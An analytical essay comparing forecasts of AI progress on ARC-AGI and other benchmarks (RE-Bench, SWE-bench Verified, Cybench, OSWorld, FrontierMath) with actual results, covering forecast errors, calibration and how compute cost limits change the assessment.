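The four forecasters on the July 2024 Metaculus question expected an AI to reach 85% in about two years, but the question resolved after five months. Their median date, 8 July 2026, was 565 days after the resolution date, and even their lower quartile was 189 days after it.

The score also surprised the people who ran the benchmark. ARC Prize called it a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and noted that OpenAI's GPT models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. At that pace, 85% would have been more than sixty years away. The top score in the prize contest had risen much faster, from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. At that rate, it would have reached 85% in early 2026, a few months before the forecasters' median. The median forecast was therefore reasonable for someone who followed the contest and did not know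 what OpenAI was working on.

### The error under each reading

The 565-day figure depends on accepting o3's high-compute run, which cost far more than the public leaderboard allowed. The same forecast looks much more accurate under stricter conditions.

| What has to reach 85% | Date | Error of the median | Place in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI system, at any cost | 20 December 2024 | 565 days too late | Before the lower quartile |
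| A system costing less than $10,000, provisional results allowed | 18 November 2025 | 232 days too late | Between the lower quartile and the median |
| A system costing less than $10,000, verified results only | 11 December 2025 | 209 days too late | Between the lower quartile and the median |
| A contest entry under the prize rules, on ARC-AGI-2 | 4 December 2026 | 149 days too early | Between the median and the upper quartile |

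The cost limit removes about three-fifths of the error. The remaining error is about seven months on a two-year forecast, well inside the range the forecasters considered likely. In the last row they were too optimistic, although by then the contest had moved to harder puzzles.

Even the largest error is weak evidence of a general bias, because it involved one event and four forecasters. When forecasters are well calibrated, a quarter of events should still happen before their lower-quartile dates.

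If the October question's rules include the cost limit, forecasters erred in both directions. The January 2025 median would have been four or five months too early, and the November median six or seven months too late.

### What Chollet, Knoop and Greenblatt expected

On the day the 2024 contest opened, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet in the interview *Francois Chollet* (2024) whether the largest language model might reach 80% within a year. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" but did not rule it out. He added that how a model reached that score would matter, since training on millions of similar puzzles would still be a kind of memorisation.

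o3-preview passed 80% on the semi-private set six months later, but only in the high-compute run. The low-compute run stopped at 75.7%, so Chollet's doubts would have held up against it.

Patel also said in the interview that people who believed in scaling, or training larger models on more data, accepted that language models also had to adapt while working on a problem, but thought developers could add this ability fairly easily. Chollet replied that this was "not a straightforward thing" and that the ability to adapt was the important part.

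After the o3 test, Chollet still thought that progress needed new ideas. But OpenAI had added the missing ability within months. People who believed in scaling were closer on the timing, even if Chollet was right that larger models alone would not be enough.

Patel had also asked why ARC-AGI would not follow the pattern of other benchmarks, where scores rose slowly and then quickly once models had the general idea. Chollet called that an empirical question.

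Knoop did not expect anyone to win the Grand Prize in 2024, and his "prior" was that the benchmark would take years to solve. He was right under the prize rules, since the first winner came two and a half years later.

Greenblatt gave probabilities in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), the post that introduced his program-writing method. They came with conditions instead of dates:

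- Greenblatt imagined three top engineers with a year, $10 million of computing and the ability to retrain GPT-4o. He gave them a 70% chance of beating typical online workers on the public evaluation set for less than $100 per task, and a 35% chance of reaching 85%. He guessed that such workers would score about 70%.
- If a next-generation model had much better vision, he gave his own method a 60% chance of beating those workers with it and a 30% chance of reaching 85%.

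Nobody ran either experiment, so the o3 result cannot show whether these odds were right, but it fits the first pair fairly well. On the public set, the low-compute run scored 82.8% for about $17 per task at ARC Prize's original price. That score is well above Greenblatt's guess for online workers and slightly below 85%. The high-compute run scored above 85% but cost far more than $100 per task.

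Greenblatt also expected ARC-AGI to be "one benchmark among many that just gets solved by scale". Of the three, he came closest to predicting what happened in 2024, although he thought a score of 85% was less likely than not in both of his scenarios.

### Forecasts of the prize contest

The contest had fixed rules and a public ranking, so its forecasters did not have to guess whether a costly run would count. They were still badly wrong in 2024. In Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024), 45 people forecast the winner's score. Their final forecast gave a 94% chance to a score from 55% up to 70%, and a 2% chance to a score from 40% up to 55%. The winning score was 53.5%, which fell in the lower range.

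A Brier score measures the size of such an error by adding the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The crowd's final forecast works out at about 1.85, while giving every range the same probability would have scored 0.80.

The simple Brier score makes the crowd look worse than it was, because it gives no credit for a near miss and the winner was only 1.5 points below the favoured range. The crowd probably missed because MindsAI, whose 55.5% was in that range, was not eligible to win. The forecasters seem to have judged the technology well but overlooked a contest rule.

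Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025) excluded the scores of disqualified entries. The 17 forecasters put a 54% probability on a score from 20% up to 30%, and most of the remaining probability on higher scores. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03%. The forecasters' Brier score was about 0.31, compared with 0.88 for spreading the probability evenly across the ranges.

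Both forecasts date from the end of the contest, when people could already see the entrants' provisional scores. They are therefore weak evidence of how well anyone could predict AI progress a year or two ahead.

Good Judgment Open's forecasters did less well on a question about which organisation would do best in 2025. The 23 forecasters gave a total of 73% to six well-known AI companies, although the contest rules excluded most of those companies' best models. They gave 28% to the correct answer, "Another organization".

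By the start of August, 124 Metaculus users had forecast the top score on the 2025 contest's public leaderboard at the end of that month. Their median was 23.95%, with quartiles of 21.96% and 26.68%. NVARC's winning score in November was almost the same as that median, though it was measured on the private set.

Manifold traders were at first too optimistic about the Grand Prize. Just before the o3 announcement, they put the chance of a winning score by the end of 2025 at 49%, but nobody reached one, partly because the contest had moved to ARC-AGI-2.

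Similar odds for the following year turned out to be slightly low. In June 2026, Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* stood at 45%, and Faisal reports that ARC Prize announced the winning results on 4 December. One of the two events forecast at near 50% happened, which is about what good calibration would produce.

### Better AI or more money

The cheaper run of o3-preview beat the previous leader by 22 points while staying within the same cost limit, which is the clearest sign of a more capable model. Extra computing added the next 12 points and took the score past 85%.

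Reaching the 85% threshold would have cost o3-preview roughly $155,000 at ARC Prize's current price, assuming each doubling of computing added the same number of points. The high-compute run used 172 times as much computing as the low-compute run, or about 7.4 doublings, which added about 1.6 points each. At that rate, getting from 75.7% to 85% would have taken nearly six doublings, or about 58 times the low-compute cost. Two runs are too few to check whether the gain was steady, but any plausible figure is far above $10,000.

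More spending could also have raised the scores of older models. Greenblatt's method gained about three points each time he doubled the number of programs that GPT-4o wrote, and he estimated that it would need about two million programs per task to reach 70%. Reaching 85% with o3-preview cost several times less than the millions of dollars that Chollet and colleagues had estimated for Greenblatt's method, and OpenAI was willing to pay that amount. To predict the date, a forecaster would have had to anticipate both the lower cost and OpenAI's spending.

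Cheap programs were also getting close. ARC Prize reported that a combination of contest entries scored 81%, five points above o3-preview's low-compute run, though on different tasks. The combination also scored 25 points above the best single entry, evidently because different teams had solved different puzzles.

ARC Prize did not explain how it combined the entries. If it counted a puzzle as solved whenever any entry solved it, a working program would have scored lower, because it would also have had to pick the right answer from many wrong ones. Either way, forecasters could not have used the 81% score, since ARC Prize first mentioned it on the day of the o3 announcement.

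The price soon fell, as ARC Prize had predicted. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 85% within the cost limit in December 2025, so OpenAI's spending on o3 brought forward the date for reaching 85% by about a year. Greenblatt had argued in June 2024 that benchmarks should allow more computing because an expensive success gives early warning. If an AI can do a task at ten times the cost of human labour, it will probably do it much more cheaply within a few years.

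### Faster progress on the harder versions

On the day of the o3 announcement, Chollet also predicted that ARC-AGI-2 might reduce o3's score to under 30% even with high compute, while a smart person would still score over 95%. The released o3 scored about 3% at its medium setting in April 2025. That was far below Chollet's figure, but the released o3 was a different model and used less compute than the one he had in mind. In May, ARC Prize reported that all the top AI models scored below 5%.

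Anyone who took those scores as a sign of slow progress would soon have been wrong.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Released o3, medium setting | About 3% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's program, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
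| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | 91.25% |

The contest winners' scores are from the private set, and the others are from the semi-private set. Newer models had probably seen ARC data in training, which may have contributed to the rise, though ARC Prize could not tell how much.

Some forecasters were working from old scores. In early 2026, a trader on Manifold put the chance of any model passing 90% by the start of April at less than 5%, because the best score was about 54% and the jump would be the largest in the benchmark's history. Another trader called this "outdated analysis". Gemini 3 Deep Think had already scored 84.6%, which the market's creator noted on 16 February. The low estimate may still have been sensible, since the market stood at only 18% in late March.

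ARC Prize also seems to have expected slower progress on efficiency. In December 2025 it wrote that engineering was now the main obstacle to a high score, while efficiency still needed "science and ideas". A year later, four teams passed 85% within the contest's tight computing limits. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, using four L4 graphics processors for twelve hours. The system ran a compressed version of an open-source language model, and Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices. If other leading teams worked in a similar way, engineering closed much of the efficiency gap too.

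By mid-2026, Metaculus users had adjusted their forecasts to the higher scores. A question on the best ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 had 755 forecasters, many more than either 85% question, and their median forecast was 96.5%, with quartiles of 94.4% and 98.3%. But scores were already so high that forecasters had little left to predict.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, rose from near zero to a high level even faster. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By September, ARC Prize had measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra even with the standard test software. The pattern Patel described in 2024, a long period of low scores followed by a sudden rise, has now appeared on all three versions, so a low current score was a poor guide to how long each version would remain difficult for AI.

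### Forecasts for 2025 on other benchmarks

The ARC-AGI questions attract attention partly because the o3 result was so surprising, which makes them a poor sample of AI forecasts. A survey with questions chosen in advance is a better test. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI later compared the 421 participants' forecasts with the results.

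Five of the questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench measures performance on open-ended machine-learning problems, with 1 as the level of human experts.

| Benchmark | Subject | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
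| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 13 points too low on OSWorld. The largest miss was on Cybench, where it was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the explanations some participants had left and found two likely reasons for this. Participants had judged the tasks to be hard without extending the existing trend, and they had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks.

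These errors are small compared with those in the o3 episode. Cybench scores rose 47 points during the year, so if the rise was steady, they passed the forecast of 62% about five months early. The forecast on the July Metaculus question was off by nearly 19 months without a cost limit and by about seven months with one. A forecast for a fixed date one year away is also easier than one for an event that might be several years away.

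The participants also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, with an average of 81% across the five benchmarks.

o3 affected this survey too, because OpenAI announced its FrontierMath score on the same day as the ARC-AGI results. Before that day, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual result. Afterwards, it was about 10% too high. The overall median may therefore owe some of its accuracy to errors that cancelled out. The author of Epoch AI's review also admits to having reacted too strongly to o3 and having expected a score clearly above 50%.

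The survey's participants were not typical of the public or even of forecasters. AI Digest recruited them mostly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Participants who expected this by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no better than those who expected it later, which suggests that the group did well for reasons other than just expecting fast progress when fast progress came.

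Even this optimistic group underestimated AI revenue. Its median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated baseline, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculated that with an up-to-date baseline, even participants who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only about $19 billion.
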